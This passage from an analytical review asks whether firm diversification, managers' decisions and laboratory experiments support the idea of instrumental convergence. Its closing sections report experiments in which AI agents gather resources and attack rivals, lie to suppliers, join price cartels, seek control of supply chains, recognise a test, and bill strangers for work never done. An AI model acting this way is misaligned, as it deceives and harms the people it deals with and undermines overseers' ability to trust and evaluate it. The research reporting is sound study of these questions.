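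If managers diversify to protect themselves, they should do so more where no owner is strong enough to stop them. In 1981 the finance scholars Yakov Amihud and Baruch Lev tested this by comparing large American firms with and without a dominant shareholder. They found that firms without one made more mergers with unrelated businesses.

Firms without a dominant owner also tend to be larger, and a large firm may diversify because it has outgrown its first market. Managers' own shareholdings raise a more serious objection. Managers with much of their wealth in the firm's shares have the most to fear from its risks, so they should diversify more than others. But in 1997 David Denis, Diane Denis and Atulya Sarin found that firms whose managers owned more shares were less diversified. This suggests that managers diversify most when other people bear the cost, but it does not rule out fear for one's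 job as a motive, because managers with more shares would also have lost more from a bad purchase.

### Managers with cash to spend

In 1986 the economist Michael Jensen offered another explanation. Some firms have more cash than they can invest profitably in their own business. Shareholders would benefit if the firm paid out the excess, but managers gain power, and often higher pay, by running a larger firm. Jensen's main example was the American oil industry. When oil prices rose in the 1970s, oil companies spent part of the extra cash on unrelated businesses. Exxon, for example, bought Reliance Electric, which made electric motors.

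The economist Owen Lamont found that when oil prices collapsed in 1986, oil companies cut investment in their other divisions, compared with firms in the same industries that had no oil. The collapse had not changed what those divisions could earn, so their budgets must have depended partly on oil money. This fits Jensen's account, but it also fits a less critical one, in which the divisions had good projects and could not borrow enough to replace the lost cash.

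The best objection to Jensen is that shareholders, as well as managers, may want a firm with spare cash to enter a new industry. In Gomes and Livdan's model, shareholders want this once the firm has outgrown its first sector. To tell such a move from waste, a researcher needs to know whether the new business earned more than shareholders could have earned by investing the money elsewhere.

*Disappearing Discounts* studies conglomerates in which hedge funds bought stakes and pressed for changes. Their discount disappeared, while it grew at similar firms without such pressure. The targeted firms also invested more in divisions with good opportunities. If their earlier investments had already been the best ones for shareholders, pressure from a shareholder should not have helped. But hedge funds choose targets they expect to improve, so the result is weak evidence about conglomerates they left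 alone.

### Firms that depend on one partner

In their 1978 book *The External Control of Organizations*, Jeffrey Pfeffer and Gerald Salancik explained diversification as a way for a firm to depend less on other organisations. Suppose the motor firm sells 80 per cent of its motors to one maker of washing machines. If that customer demands a lower price or a different design, the firm can hardly refuse. If pumps and lifts grew to half of sales, losing the customer would hurt less, and the firm could refuse more of the customer's demands.

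This account is the closest of the three to instrumental convergence. Whether a firm wants profit, growth or family control, it has reason to avoid taking orders from a customer. Dependence on one partner also limits what a firm can reach, and counting its markets would not reveal that limit. The motor firm might have the machines to make five products and still be unable to make any of them against its customer's wishes.

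Pfeffer had tested part of the theory in 1972. He found that American manufacturers bought more firms in the industries with which they traded most, as we would expect if they wanted control over suppliers and customers. When Sydney Finkelstein repeated the analysis in 1997, he found a weaker relationship. Both studies concern firms that buy into the industries they depend on, rather than firms that diversify so that each trading partner matters less. A firm may also buy a supplier simply to save the cost of negotiating with it.

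Researchers could test the theory directly by checking whether firms diversify after a single customer becomes dominant, and whether their bargaining position then improves. Even a positive result would not answer the strongest objection, that the theory does not identify who benefits. Managers may value independence from a demanding customer more than the owners do, since the owners pay for the new business.

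### Divisions that bargain over capital

The three accounts treat the firm's management as a single decision-maker. In a diversified firm, division managers also have their own interests. Briglauer describes the hopeful view, in which head office knows its divisions better than a bank would and can move money to the best projects. Unlike a bank, head office also controls the divisions' assets, so it has more reason to monitor the divisions. But division managers who do not receive the full reward for good results may put in less effort.

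Raghuram Rajan, Henri Servaes and Luigi Zingales explained in 2000 how such bargaining can make head office invest badly even when it wants the best for the firm. In a simplified version of their model, a pump division can create 100 million dollars and a lift division can create 20 million. Head office can't promise in advance how it will divide the total, so the two managers bargain over it and each gets half. Either manager can instead pick a project that the other can't claim a share of, but these guarded projects create 30 per cent less. If one manager picks a guarded project, so does the other.

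| Where the capital goes | Pumps can create | Lifts can create | Each manager's half | Pump manager's result if guarding | What happens | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Where it earns most | 100 | 20 | 60 | 70 | Both guard | 84 |
| Partly moved to lifts | 75 | 35 | 55 | 52.5 | Both share | 110 |

With the otherwise best allocation of capital, the pump manager prefers to guard, and the firm ends up with 84 million. If head office moves capital to the weaker division, the pump manager has less to protect, and the firm ends up with 110 million. Two separate firms would have created 120 million. The combined firm falls short because its divisions differ. If each could create 60 million, neither manager would gain by guarding, and head office would not need to move capital.

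In data on diversified American firms, Rajan and colleagues found, as the model predicts, that when divisions differed more in their resources and opportunities, more investment went to those with poor opportunities and the firm was worth less. But firms partly choose how different their divisions are, so the lower value might have arisen because weak firms ended up with badly matched divisions. Lamont and Polk, in *Does diversification destroy value?*, addressed this by using industry-wide changes in investment, which a single firm does not control. When these changes made a firm's divisions more different, its value fell.

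The strongest objection is that outsiders cannot see a division's opportunities. Researchers usually infer them from single-business firms in the same industry, and Boguth and colleagues found that those firms are a poor guide. Money that seems to go to a weak division may be going to one with better prospects than its industry. Lamont and Polk report that measurement error does not explain their result. That makes it the better evidence that differences between divisions are costly, though it doesn't show that bargaining is the reason.

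### Whose options they are

If managers diversify to protect their jobs or enlarge their budgets and the owners lose, diversification is instrumental behaviour by the managers, not by the firm as a whole. It could still support the convergence reading among managers, because a larger and safer firm would help them all, though one may want a secure income, another prestige, and a third the chance to build better lifts. But managers may also reduce what the firm can do in order to keep what they have. In the bargaining example, the pump manager gives up 30 per cent of the division's output to keep control of the rest.

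The owners and both managers in that example would all prefer a firm that created 120 million and shared it equally. Head office spreads its capital more evenly because it cannot make a promise that the managers would believe. From outside, the firm looks as if it is keeping both businesses strong to preserve its options. A single agent with the same two projects would put the capital where it earned most.

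## Surveys and case studies: how managers create, hold and give up options

Investment records and share prices show what firms did, but not how their managers decided. To try to find out, researchers have sent questionnaires to thousands of firms and held long interviews at a few.

### How many firms use the formal method

For *The theory and practice of corporate finance*, Graham and Harvey (2001) approached about 4,440 companies and received replies from 392 chief financial officers (CFOs), a response rate of nearly 9 per cent. The CFOs rated how often their firms used each of a dozen techniques for choosing projects, from 0 for "never" to 4 for "always". About three quarters answered 3 or 4 for net present value, the discounted value of a project's expected income minus its cost. Just over a quarter did so for real options.

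That quarter probably overstates use of the formal method. The item read "We incorporate the 'real options' of a project when evaluating it", and a CFO could agree after only discussing whether the firm could sell a plant later. In a shorter account of the survey, *How Do CFOs Make Capital Budgeting and Capital Structure Decisions?*, Graham and Harvey suggest that most firms use real options as a planning aid and don't calculate their value. They cite a survey by Alex Triantis of about 35 companies that used real options, only a third of which were trying to calculate precise values.

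Other surveys found lower figures. In 2000 the consultancy Bain & Company asked 451 senior executives about 25 management tools. According to the magazine CFO, 9 per cent used real options, and 32 per cent of users gave them up that year, against an average of 11 per cent for all the tools. In 2007 the finance scholar Stanley Block reported that 40 of 279 large American companies (14 per cent) used real options. Non-users most often blamed a lack of support from top management. Others said discounted cash flow already worked, real options were too complicated, or they encouraged too much risk-taking.

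These surveys asked different questions, so their figures do not form a trend. Use of real options has grown since 2001, but older methods still dominate. In the Association for Financial Professionals' *AFP Survey Finds 1 in 2 Organizations Adjust Hurdle Rates* (2026), 83 per cent of organisations used discounted cash flow to value investments.

### Acting on an option without pricing it

A firm can respond to the value of waiting without calculating it. In the earlier example of McDonald and Siegel's model, with a payout of 4 per cent and volatility of 20 per cent, the firm should invest once the project is worth twice its cost, which is when it pays 8 per cent of that cost each year. A manager who requires an annual return of at least 8 per cent on cost, or payback within twelve and a half years, will invest at the same moment even without knowing about real options.

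Graham and Harvey note that crude rules of this kind often give answers close to those of an optimal rule that allows for options. McGrath, Ferrier and Mendelow point out in *Real Options as Engines of Choice and Heterogeneity* that firms also demand higher returns than the net present value rule requires, and keep underperforming investments for longer. In *Real options pricing and organizations*, Kogut and Kulatilaka (2004) suggest that this happens because firms that ignore options do badly, so organisations invent rules of thumb that make up for their managers' biases.

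A fixed rule isn't enough, however, because if volatility in the example rose to 30 per cent, the required return would have to rise from 8 to about 11 per cent. Half of the organisations in the 2026 survey adjust their required returns for market volatility, politics and regulation. But a high required return may also reflect a shortage of funds or distrust of optimistic forecasts, so it is only weak evidence that managers value waiting.

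The CFOs' answers about borrowing are better evidence. When deciding how much to borrow, they cared most about preserving "financial flexibility", ahead of minimising the cost of capital. Many of them did not use real options to choose projects, yet they still cared about being able to act later.

### Two reasons to diversify

Raynor (2000), in *Real Organizations for Real Options*, looked for options inside two diversified firms. In autumn 1999 he interviewed 13 executives at Sprint, an American telephone company, and 8 at AlliedSignal, which made aerospace equipment, chemicals and car parts. He asked how each firm organised its divisions, paid their managers and set strategy.

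Raynor chose the firms because they seemed to have diversified for different reasons. AlliedSignal's predecessor was a chemicals company whose businesses suffered in recessions. From 1979 it bought businesses in electronics, health care, car parts and aerospace to find growth and steadier earnings. Raynor calls such a firm a growth diversifier.

Sprint began in 1901 as a local telephone company in Kansas. By 1999 it also owned a long-distance network, a mobile telephone business called PCS, and a stake in an internet provider. Nobody knew whether customers would want all these services from one supplier, but owning them gave Sprint the option to combine them if customers did. Raynor calls Sprint a real option diversifier. To exercise its option, Sprint would have to pay to make the divisions work together.

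The two firms ran their divisions differently:

| | Sprint | AlliedSignal |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting | All the major divisions reported to the chief operating officer | Divisions that worked together formed permanent groups |
| Division heads' bonuses in 1999 | 50 to 65 per cent depended on their own division, the rest on other divisions and on cross-selling | Most depended only on their own unit. In aerospace, half depended on shared results |
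| Changes to bonuses | The firm redesigned the scheme every year | The firm kept to a simple formula and rarely overrode it |
| Strategy | Divisions had wide freedom, but head office intervened in detail to keep their services compatible | Divisions proposed plans, and head office approved them |

Raynor argues that Sprint's looser arrangements kept its options open. A permanent group makes some divisions easier to combine and others harder, and Sprint did not yet know which combinations it would need. Its bonuses gave managers a reason to look for joint projects before anyone could say what those projects would earn. The firm measured cross-selling by units sold because it could not yet measure the profit. Cross-selling determined 40 per cent of the PCS head's bonus in 1998, but only 10 per cent in 1999.

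Sprint also restricted its divisions to protect options it had not used. PCS wanted customers with internet telephones to choose their own start page. Head office insisted on a fixed Sprint page, so that the firm could later offer one common entry point on all its networks. PCS gave up a feature it thought customers wanted so that Sprint might offer a better product later.

This decision casts doubt on Raynor's suggestion that a firm can hold an option to combine divisions almost indefinitely at no material cost, as long as the divisions don't suffer from it. PCS had to accept a restriction, and executives spent time on complicated bonuses and repeated reviews. Raynor also writes that Sprint had to act fast because rivals and new technology could make a combined service obsolete, which is hard to reconcile with an option that lasts almost indefinitely.

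Raynor acknowledges that the comparison can suggest explanations but not test them. He classified Sprint as a real option diversifier partly because the links between its divisions were changing, so it is not surprising that he found flexible arrangements there. The contrast was also less sharp than the labels suggest. In early 1999 AlliedSignal had 150 senior people help redesign its aerospace business, and the company's chief operating officer, Fred Poses, said the structure had changed dramatically.

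### What it took to use the option at Sprint

In the spring of 1998 Sprint's senior managers announced One Sprint, a programme to sell local, long-distance and mobile services together. They created two senior posts for it, one responsible for products and marketing, and the other for networks and billing.

The first step was to sell long-distance calls to local customers. Sprint had tried passing customers' details from the local division to the long-distance division, but local staff had little reason to help. A joint team then designed a package that only the local division's staff would sell. Where Sprint ran the local network, its share of the residential long-distance market reached over 27 per cent, compared with 7 per cent nationally. Some of that lead may have come from being the local telephone company.

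Combining long-distance and mobile calls proved harder. A pricing specialist at PCS proposed selling customers a block of minutes that they could use for either. The long-distance division liked the idea, partly because it could earn 10 cents a minute instead of 5. PCS's managers resisted. Their division was losing 2 per cent of its customers in each period and the long-distance division 6 per cent, and they feared that a joint product would leave both losing 4 per cent. They also said they couldn't change anything in the last quarter of the year.

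Two head-office executives pressed them to go ahead. One, Al Kurtze, had been chief operating officer of PCS and could explain how to introduce the product during that quarter. He made sure that Sprint's chief operating officer called the meetings. By August 1999 the two divisions had agreed to a trial in part of the country.

Basic option models treat the price of exercising an option as known. Sprint had owned both businesses for years, and the idea came from inside PCS, but getting a trial still took months of argument. Exercising the option also required time from people who knew PCS well enough to answer its objections. According to Raynor, AlliedSignal's head office could not have intervened in the same way because its executives lacked up-to-date technical knowledge of the divisions.

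### What became of the two firms

Both firms announced mergers in 1999. Sprint agreed to join the telephone company MCI WorldCom, but American and European regulators objected, and the firms abandoned the deal in 2000. Sprint had given PCS its own class of shares but kept the right to recombine them with its other shares if the businesses grew closer. It used that right in 2004. The next year it merged with Nextel, another mobile company, and in 2006 it separated its local telephone business as a new firm, Embarq, which ended One Sprint's original combination of services. T-Mobile took over Sprint in 2020 and sold Sprint's old long-distance network for one dollar in 2023.

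In the late 1990s Sprint spent over a billion dollars on "wireless cable" businesses, mainly to offer broadband to homes. It stopped signing up customers for the service in 2001 but kept the radio licences. Frequencies in the same band later became a central part of T-Mobile's 5G mobile network, a use nobody had planned when Sprint bought the businesses.

AlliedSignal merged with Honeywell in December 1999 and took its name. The combined firm later spun off several businesses that AlliedSignal had owned when Raynor studied it. A nylon and chemicals business became AdvanSix in 2016, and the turbocharger business became Garrett Motion in 2018. In February 2025, a few months after the investment firm Elliott called for a break-up, Honeywell announced that it would split into three companies. The materials business became Solstice in October 2025, and Honeywell scheduled aerospace and automation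 to separate in the second half of 2026.

These histories do not show which firm diversified more wisely. An option that costs 10 million dollars and has a one-in-four chance of paying 100 million is a good purchase, even though three in four buyers will lose their money. With only two firms, an analyst can't tell bad luck from bad judgement. The mergers also brought in new managers and new businesses, so later results don't reflect the original decisions alone.

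Some of the options did prove usable. Sprint recombined its shares and could still separate its local business, as Raynor thought a real option diversifier should be able to do. But AlliedSignal's divisions also turned out to be separable, and leaving a business is one of the five basic options that Trigeorgis and Reuer list. Raynor's distinction therefore applies to options to combine businesses, and doesn't show that growth diversifiers have few options of other kinds.

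### Why projects are hard to stop

Poses told Raynor that AlliedSignal had spread its efforts too thinly, and added, "we didn't kill projects". Adner and Levinthal (2004), in *What Is Not a Real Option*, treat the failure to stop projects as a basic problem for the theory. They argue that spending money in stages creates an option only if the firm can stop after bad news. A firm that cannot stop has only divided one large payment into several small ones.

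Suppose the motor firm can spend 15 million dollars on a prototype. A year later it will learn whether finishing the motor would gain 40 million or lose 20 million, and the two outcomes are equally likely.

| How often the firm stops after bad news | Average gain (millions of dollars) |
|---|---|
| Always | 5 |
| Half the time | 0 |
| Never | −5 |

An analyst who assumes that the firm always stops will approve the prototype, but the prototype loses money on average if the firm stops less than half the time. The article *Reality Check for Real Options* quotes Nalin Kulatilaka's warning that "you can make any project look good if you build in enough options." It also notes that a firm without the discipline to stop can lose everything it has invested so far.

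Letting a financial option lapse is easier than stopping a research project. The option has an expiry date, the market supplies a price every day, and the holder can't change what the share is worth. A research project usually has no expiry date, and its team can try to improve it. If a new motor fails in lifts, the team can propose using it in pumps, and if it is too heavy, they can ask for another year. A success proves that a project can work, but a failure shows only that one version did not work in one market by one date. Adner and Levinthal call this the "impossibility of proving failure".

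A series of small extensions can therefore be expensive even when the team is right that success is possible. Suppose each attempt costs 5 million and has a one-in-five chance of gaining 20 million. Each attempt loses only 1 million on average. A firm that keeps trying until one succeeds will make five attempts on average, spending 25 million to gain 20 million, yet the success will seem to justify the team's persistence.

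Sprint's ION was a project of this kind, a plan to carry many services over one network using some unproven technology. Managers had committed themselves to 100,000 sales a quarter, but when the firm cut much of the automated sales system, they considered lowering the forecast. They revised the business case every six months, and the head of the long-distance division admitted that their commitments could become "too fluid". It is sensible to revise a forecast when the facts change, but managers can't use a target to decide when to stop if they change it whenever the project falls short. Sprint cancelled ION in 2001.

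Executives and project managers also see the same project differently. An executive with twenty projects can lose one without much harm, and so holds an option. The manager of that one project may lose a job or a reputation, a position Adner and Levinthal call "being the option". The manager's commitment makes the project more likely to succeed and harder to close. At one technology firm they spoke to, staff used "death row" for projects that the firm had formally decided to end but kept reprieving.

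Adner and Levinthal's remedy is to set a project's market, technical goals and deadline in advance, and to close the project if it misses them. They accept that a firm following this rule will sometimes discard an unexpected discovery. They conclude that option methods suit foreign factories and technology licences better than open-ended research. They also predict that firms that manage projects as real options will abandon more of them, and do so sooner, than other firms.

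### Three replies

McGrath and colleagues replied that flexibility includes more than abandonment. A firm can also change a project's scale, redirect it or design it for other uses. They compared a project to an expedition that sails upriver in search of gold. The captain learns about the river on the way and finds the gold nearer the coast than expected, so the firm builds a railway instead of relying on boats. If the firm had followed a rule fixed before departure, it would have ignored what the crew learned.

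They also blame poor management, rather than the theory, for failures to stop. Firms can set spending limits, have someone other than a project's founder judge it, and make failure less damaging to careers. Their main example is a team that planned a large, irreversible investment in Bluetooth. On McGrath's advice, the team started with small markets and existing technology instead. The firm later closed the separate venture and moved the work into an existing business, which was easier because the firm had spent less. The example shows that investing in stages can work, but the account comes from the adviser who proposed the change, and nobody knows what the firm would have done without that advice.

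Zardkoohi (2004) argued in *Do Real Options Lead to Escalation of Commitment?* that when returns are volatile, a firm needs freedom over when to use an option, so a strict deadline can be a mistake. This is sound, since the managers who kept gold mines open after prices fell may have been right to wait, and someone who counted only closures would have mistaken their patience for weakness. Zardkoohi also claimed that firms seldom persist with failing projects unless they are regulated or do not seek profit. That is harder to accept, because AlliedSignal sought profit and its own chief operating officer described the problem there.

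Kogut and Kulatilaka's argument about rules of thumb, part of the same exchange, gives a reason to expect firms to develop ways of stopping projects, such as fixed reviews. But a rule that helps firms survive on average may not work for every project.

Adner and Levinthal (2004) responded in *Real options and real tradeoffs* that the replies had treated a strategic trade-off as a simple matter of implementation. A rule strict enough to end bad projects promptly will also end some that would have led to something new. Good management can ease this trade-off but cannot remove it, because a firm does not know in advance which failures will prove useful. *Toward a behavioral theory of real options* adds that most business assets have no market price, so managers can mistakenly drop a valuable option or use a poor one.

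A firm can sometimes end a project and keep the assets it bought for it. Sprint was able to close its home broadband service and keep the wireless frequencies because a licence can outlast the project it was bought for. A research team's knowledge is harder to keep after the team has gone, so McGrath and colleagues' case for redirecting a project is stronger for research.

### Options that exist only on paper

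The theorems count futures as if the agent can take every action in the model, but a firm's official plan may include an option to stop that its managers will never use.

Suppose a laboratory can lead to a new pump, a new lift or its own closure, while the alternative is a business with one lasting outcome. If rewards are random and γ is 1, the laboratory is the better choice for three-quarters of goals. If the firm in practice cannot close the laboratory, the share falls to two-thirds. An onlooker who counted outcomes from the official plan would therefore overestimate the firm's options. To correct the count, the onlooker would need to know who can end a project, how ending one affects that person's career, and how often the firm has ended one before.

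The theorem about shutdown fits a project team better than it fits the firm. A closed project does not reopen, so its engineers have a reason to avoid closure whether they want to build pumps, build lifts or keep their jobs. The convergence reading predicts this pattern, but here it appears in one part of the firm and reduces what the whole firm can do. The evidence for it is modest and consists mainly of managers' remarks and research on why people persist with failing plans.

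If head office wants a real choice about closing a project, it therefore has to limit the team's power to keep that project alive. In 1999 AlliedSignal began reviewing its hundred most promising growth projects, to make sure that the projects got enough attention and that divisions did not take on too many. Poses let the division managers decide which projects to pursue.

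## Experiments: people and AI agents choosing between commitment and flexibility

When AlliedSignal let a weak project continue, nobody could show that the firm had paid too much for the right to continue, because nobody knew what that right was worth. In an experiment, researchers can set the value of each option, so they can measure both giving up too much to stay flexible and the opposite mistake, committing too early.

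### Doors that disappear

In *Keeping Doors Open*, Shin and Ariely (2004) gave 157 people a computer game with three doors, each leading to a room. Players had 100 clicks and kept what they earned. Each click inside a room paid a random amount averaging 3 cents, while moving to another room used a click and paid nothing. For one group, all the doors stayed available. For the other, each click shrank the two unused doors, and a door ignored for 15 clicks disappeared permanently. Clicking on a shrinking door restored it to full size.

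All three rooms paid the same on average, so the best plan was to pick one and stay there. When the doors stayed available, players changed rooms an average of 7.5 times and gave up 8 per cent of their possible earnings. When doors could disappear, they changed rooms an average of 16.7 times and gave up 14 per cent. A perfect game earned only about 3 dollars, and the extra moves cost less than 30 cents, so these percentages may not carry over to decisions about factories.

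Some of this movement was reasonable, because players had to learn what each room paid. To reduce this need, a second experiment with 105 people gave some players a practice round and told others in advance that all three rooms paid the same on average. Both groups moved less, but the threat of losing a door still had about the same effect. Players stopped visiting their least favourite room after about 10 of 50 clicks when doors stayed available, and after about 27 when doors could disappear.

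In a third experiment, some players paid 3 cents as well as losing a click each time they changed rooms. They moved 6.7 times on average, compared with 10.8 for players who lost only a click. Shin and Ariely emphasise that people still moved more when doors could disappear. But the fee may also have reduced switching, since the number of moves fell by more than a third. With only 86 players in four groups, the test could not quite distinguish that drop from chance.

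The fourth experiment tested whether players wanted flexibility at all. The rooms now paid 2.5, 3 and 3.5 cents on average, and some players could bring back a lost door by pressing a button.

| What happened to unused doors | Average number of moves |
|---|---|
| They stayed available | 6.1 |
| They disappeared permanently | 12.8 |
| They disappeared, but the player could restore them for free | 10.4 |
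| They disappeared, and restoring one cost 6 cents | 13.0 |
| They disappeared, and restoring one cost 30 cents | 12.1 |

With the free button, losing a door did no harm, because the player could return to the room for one click, as if the door were still there. This game and the one with permanent doors offer the same futures for the same number of clicks, so an optimal agent would play them identically. People moved far more in the game with the button. Shin and Ariely conclude that players disliked seeing an option disappear, and that wanting more choices later mattered less. But players who forgot about the button would have behaved the same way, and the groups averaged only 18 people.

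### Investing too early and paying too little

People tend to make the opposite mistake when the option is to wait. In *Learning to wait*, Oprea, Friedman and Anderson (2009) offered people an investment that could expire at any moment and whose value, V, moved up and down at random. People who invested before it expired received V minus a fixed cost, and the others received nothing. As in McDonald and Siegel's model, the best policy is to invest when V first reaches a threshold. An earlier version of the paper, *A Laboratory Investigation of Deferral Options*, describes 69 subjects who each played 80 periods.

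On average, subjects invested close to the best threshold when it was only a little above the cost, but too early when it was higher. They waited for higher values in the treatments where waiting was worth more, and by the last 20 periods they had moved closer to the best threshold.

A simple calculation suggests why this mistake is hard to notice. Suppose an investment costs 100 and is now worth 100. Its value has a volatility of 20 per cent and no tendency to grow, and each year there is a 4 per cent chance that the opportunity disappears. If we ignore interest, four possible thresholds give these results:

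| Invest when V reaches | Chance of getting there in time | Gain if successful | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 120 | 69% | 20 | 13.9 |
| 150 | 44% | 50 | 22.2 |
| 200 | 25% | 100 | 25.0 |
| 300 | 11% | 200 | 22.2 |

An investor who acts at 150 instead of 200 gives up only about a tenth of the average gain and is less likely to end up with nothing. The subjects had 80 attempts to learn that waiting longer earns slightly more on average, while a firm may build a comparable factory once in ten years.

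In *Preemption Games*, Anderson, Friedman and Oprea (2008) added rivals to the same choice. The first person to invest took the whole gain. Competition led people to invest at much lower values, as theory predicts.

People also price options too low. Miller and Shapira (2004), in *An empirical test of heuristics and biases affecting real option valuation*, used a questionnaire to ask people to price rights to buy and rights to sell. Buyers and sellers of these options both named prices below expected value, and buyers' prices were consistently lower than sellers'. A buyer who dislikes risk has good reason to offer less than the expected value, so a low price is not always a mistake. Howell and Jägle (1998), in *The evaluation of real options by managers*, compared managers' intuitive valuations of growth options with a pricing model. They concluded that managers' inability to see the value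 of options could explain why firms invest too little. They also thought that a team's valuations might vary less than one manager's but would be just as biased.

Loss aversion may explain both sets of results. Players in the door game act to keep a door because they would lose it by doing nothing. In the investment game, people invest early because waiting could lose them the whole opportunity. Someone considering buying an option has nothing to lose yet. This explanation is a conjecture, since the studies used different people and tasks. If it is right, managers will tend to keep existing plants and projects for too long and pay too little for new flexibility.

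### Language models that nobody told to gather resources

Most AI agents in recent experiments are large language models, which learn from enormous amounts of text and can act through software tools. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) points out that researchers often measure power-seeking in these models by whether they evade human control. Researchers need different tests to find out whether the models gather resources or keep options open.

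*Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* (2025) placed models such as GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on a grid with scattered sources of energy. Moving used 2 units of an agent's energy, staying still used 1, and an agent with none left died. The instructions contained a description of the world and the possible actions, but no directive to survive. Agents gathered energy anyway, and when it was scarce, some models attacked others for it. Many also abandoned an assigned task when completing it meant crossing a lethal area.

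No goal in the prompt required this behaviour, so it is some of the best evidence from AI agents for the convergence reading. But the instructions described energy and death, and the models had learned from human writing, in which characters in such a world usually try to live. They may have been continuing a familiar kind of story. Gathering energy was also easy, since a nearby source could provide at least as much energy as the walk to it used.

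Another experiment involved both an option and a commitment. Suppose a seller can spend $10,000 adapting a product for one buyer, who has an option to buy it for $15,000 and would value the adapted version at $20,000. Once the seller has spent the money, the buyer can let the option lapse and offer almost nothing. If the adapted product is useless to anyone else, the seller is better off accepting.

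Language models played games of this kind in *Does a Renegotiable Option Protect Investment Between LLM Agents?* (2026). One seller, played by Anthropic's Claude Opus, reasoned that the option "doesn't bind", even though it had not been told to maximise profit. Another seller adapted its product, and the buyer then let the option lapse and made a token offer, which the seller accepted. In one set of games, Claude Opus sellers rejected only 5 of 666 offers to pay nothing. Unlike the players in the door game, these buyers had a reason to give up an option, and they showed no reluctance to do so.

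### A year with a vending machine

In a longer test, *Vending-Bench* (Petersson, 2025) had language models run a simulated vending machine business, partly to measure their ability to acquire capital. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o3-mini made a profit in most runs, but every model sometimes failed badly, for example because it forgot its orders.

In *Vending-Bench 2*, the newer version from the AI-testing company Andon Labs, each agent starts with 500 dollars and has a simulated year to find suppliers, negotiate by email and stock a vending machine. Suppliers may cheat, deliver late or go out of business, so an agent that knows a second supplier has the option to switch. The prompt tells the agent to maximise its bank balance, so an agent that accumulates money is only following instructions.

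Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) gives these average balances and describes how the models behaved:

| Model | Average final balance | Conduct |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | Never lied |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | Lied to suppliers and kept goods it had not paid for |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | Proposed or joined price cartels in all six games against other agents |
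| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | Lied to suppliers and rivals |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | Lied to suppliers but rejected collusion about thirty times |

According to Andon Labs, the best models work steadily all year and get good prices, either by negotiating persistently or by finding better suppliers. Looking for another supplier takes a few emails and some of the agent's time, so this kind of flexibility requires little effort.

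An agent that spends only 50 of its 500 dollars on drinks keeps the flexibility to change products next week, but it may pay more per can than one that spends 300. The Chinese technology outlet 新智元 reported in *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (November 2026) that Claude Fable 5.2 had placed only small orders, failed to get wholesale prices and finished 12th. The model had recognised the test and recalled details from the paper describing it, and it suspected that failing suppliers and complaining customers were traps. It may therefore have ordered little because it distrusted everyone, not because it wanted cash for other uses.

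Some agents went beyond the business they had been given. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reports that Claude Fable 5 planned to turn a competitor into a wholesale customer, "locking him into a dependent relationship where I control the supply chain". Claude Opus 5 also tried to become a wholesaler, according to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026). The prompt contained nothing about controlling supply, but control would have helped the agents reach the goal they were given, which is the pattern Omohundro predicted.

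However, Andon Labs found no such power-seeking by an earlier model in *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026), although that model also earned less than its predecessors. GPT-6 Astra earned the most without lying to anyone. Since the models had the same goal and much the same environment, the differences probably come from how their developers trained them. Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson (2026), in *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR*, also found that one model's instrumental reasoning, mostly about evading control, rose and then fell as its training continued.

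### Three days with real money

Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (September 2026) reported on seven agents that each received $300, a computer and an instruction to make as much money as possible. After 72 hours they had no revenue. One, Qwen 3.8, had billed strangers $12,431 for work it had not done. Almost all the agents slept most of the time, one for more than 40 hours without a break. Together the seven spent about $360 of their $2,100. An agent that sleeps without expecting any news keeps its cash but gains nothing else from the delay.

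In Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, three newer models each started five real businesses they had designed, with $1,000 for each. The businesses opened on 30 November 2026 and ran for 77 hours.

| Model | Sales | Average loss per business |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0 | $89 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 11 | $203 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 1 | $256 |

In *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours*, Faisal (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra came first without selling anything. Astra spent only 65 dollars per business on advertising, while Claude Fable 5.2 advertised heavily and lost more. Andon Labs' explanation is that Astra calculated that doing nothing was the most profitable strategy.

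Astra kept 900 dollars in the bank instead of spending it on advertisements, and this inaction is as hard to interpret as that of a firm that doesn't build. Keeping the money left more options open, which could be evidence for convergence. But cash was also the score, so an agent that cared nothing for future options would have kept it too if it expected advertising to lose money. Astra was also unusually cautious about rules. It refused to accept websites' terms of service on a business's behalf, and it turned away paying customers because it read a 24-hour delivery rule too literally.

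### When keeping an option has a price

People clearly pay to keep options that are worth nothing to them, at least when they can watch those options disappear. The AI experiments do not show a similar habit. Fable 5.2's small orders are the closest example, but distrust explains them at least as well as a desire to keep options open.

*Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior* (2025) compared people with five types of language model on a card game in which players learn by trial which decks pay best. All five types did better than people. They found the good decks sooner and then chose more consistently, while people kept trying other decks. The decks never disappeared, though, so the game does not test aversion to losing them. The door game with the free button would be a better test for AI agents, because the value of the options could not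 explain any extra movement.

Like the investment records, these experiments do not test the theorems' claim about most goals, because almost all of them gave every participant the same goal. A researcher could vary the goal more easily with AI agents than with firms. Tarsney describes "language agents" to which a user gives an objective in ordinary words. Agents that follow such instructions are retargetable in roughly Turner and Tadepalli's sense. A researcher could tell one vending agent to maximise profit, another to sell the widest range of drinks, and a third to receive the fewest complaints. If most of them paid for a second supplier, that would support the convergence reading, though the result would depend on which goals the researcher chose.

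The difference between optimal and actual agents is easier to measure in a small world with a known solution. *Bellman Language Models* (2026) describes a simulated coding agent that has 46 states and cannot see some of its circumstances. Researchers calculated a table giving a move for each visible state, and an agent that followed it needed 29.9 minutes per task. Claude Opus 5.5, judging quickly, chose the table's move in 54 per cent of states and needed 33 minutes. Claude Opus 5, which reasoned first, chose it in 59 per cent and needed 32.2 minutes.

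Someone who used the table to predict each move would therefore have been wrong in more than two fifths of the states, even though the model's choices took only about a tenth longer. Claude also wrote this simulated world, so the figures may not hold elsewhere. For the theorems, the direction of such departures matters more than their number, because random departures would weaken the tendency that the theorems describe, while a consistent preference for closing options could reverse it. People in the door game mostly departed from the best plan by keeping too many doors open.
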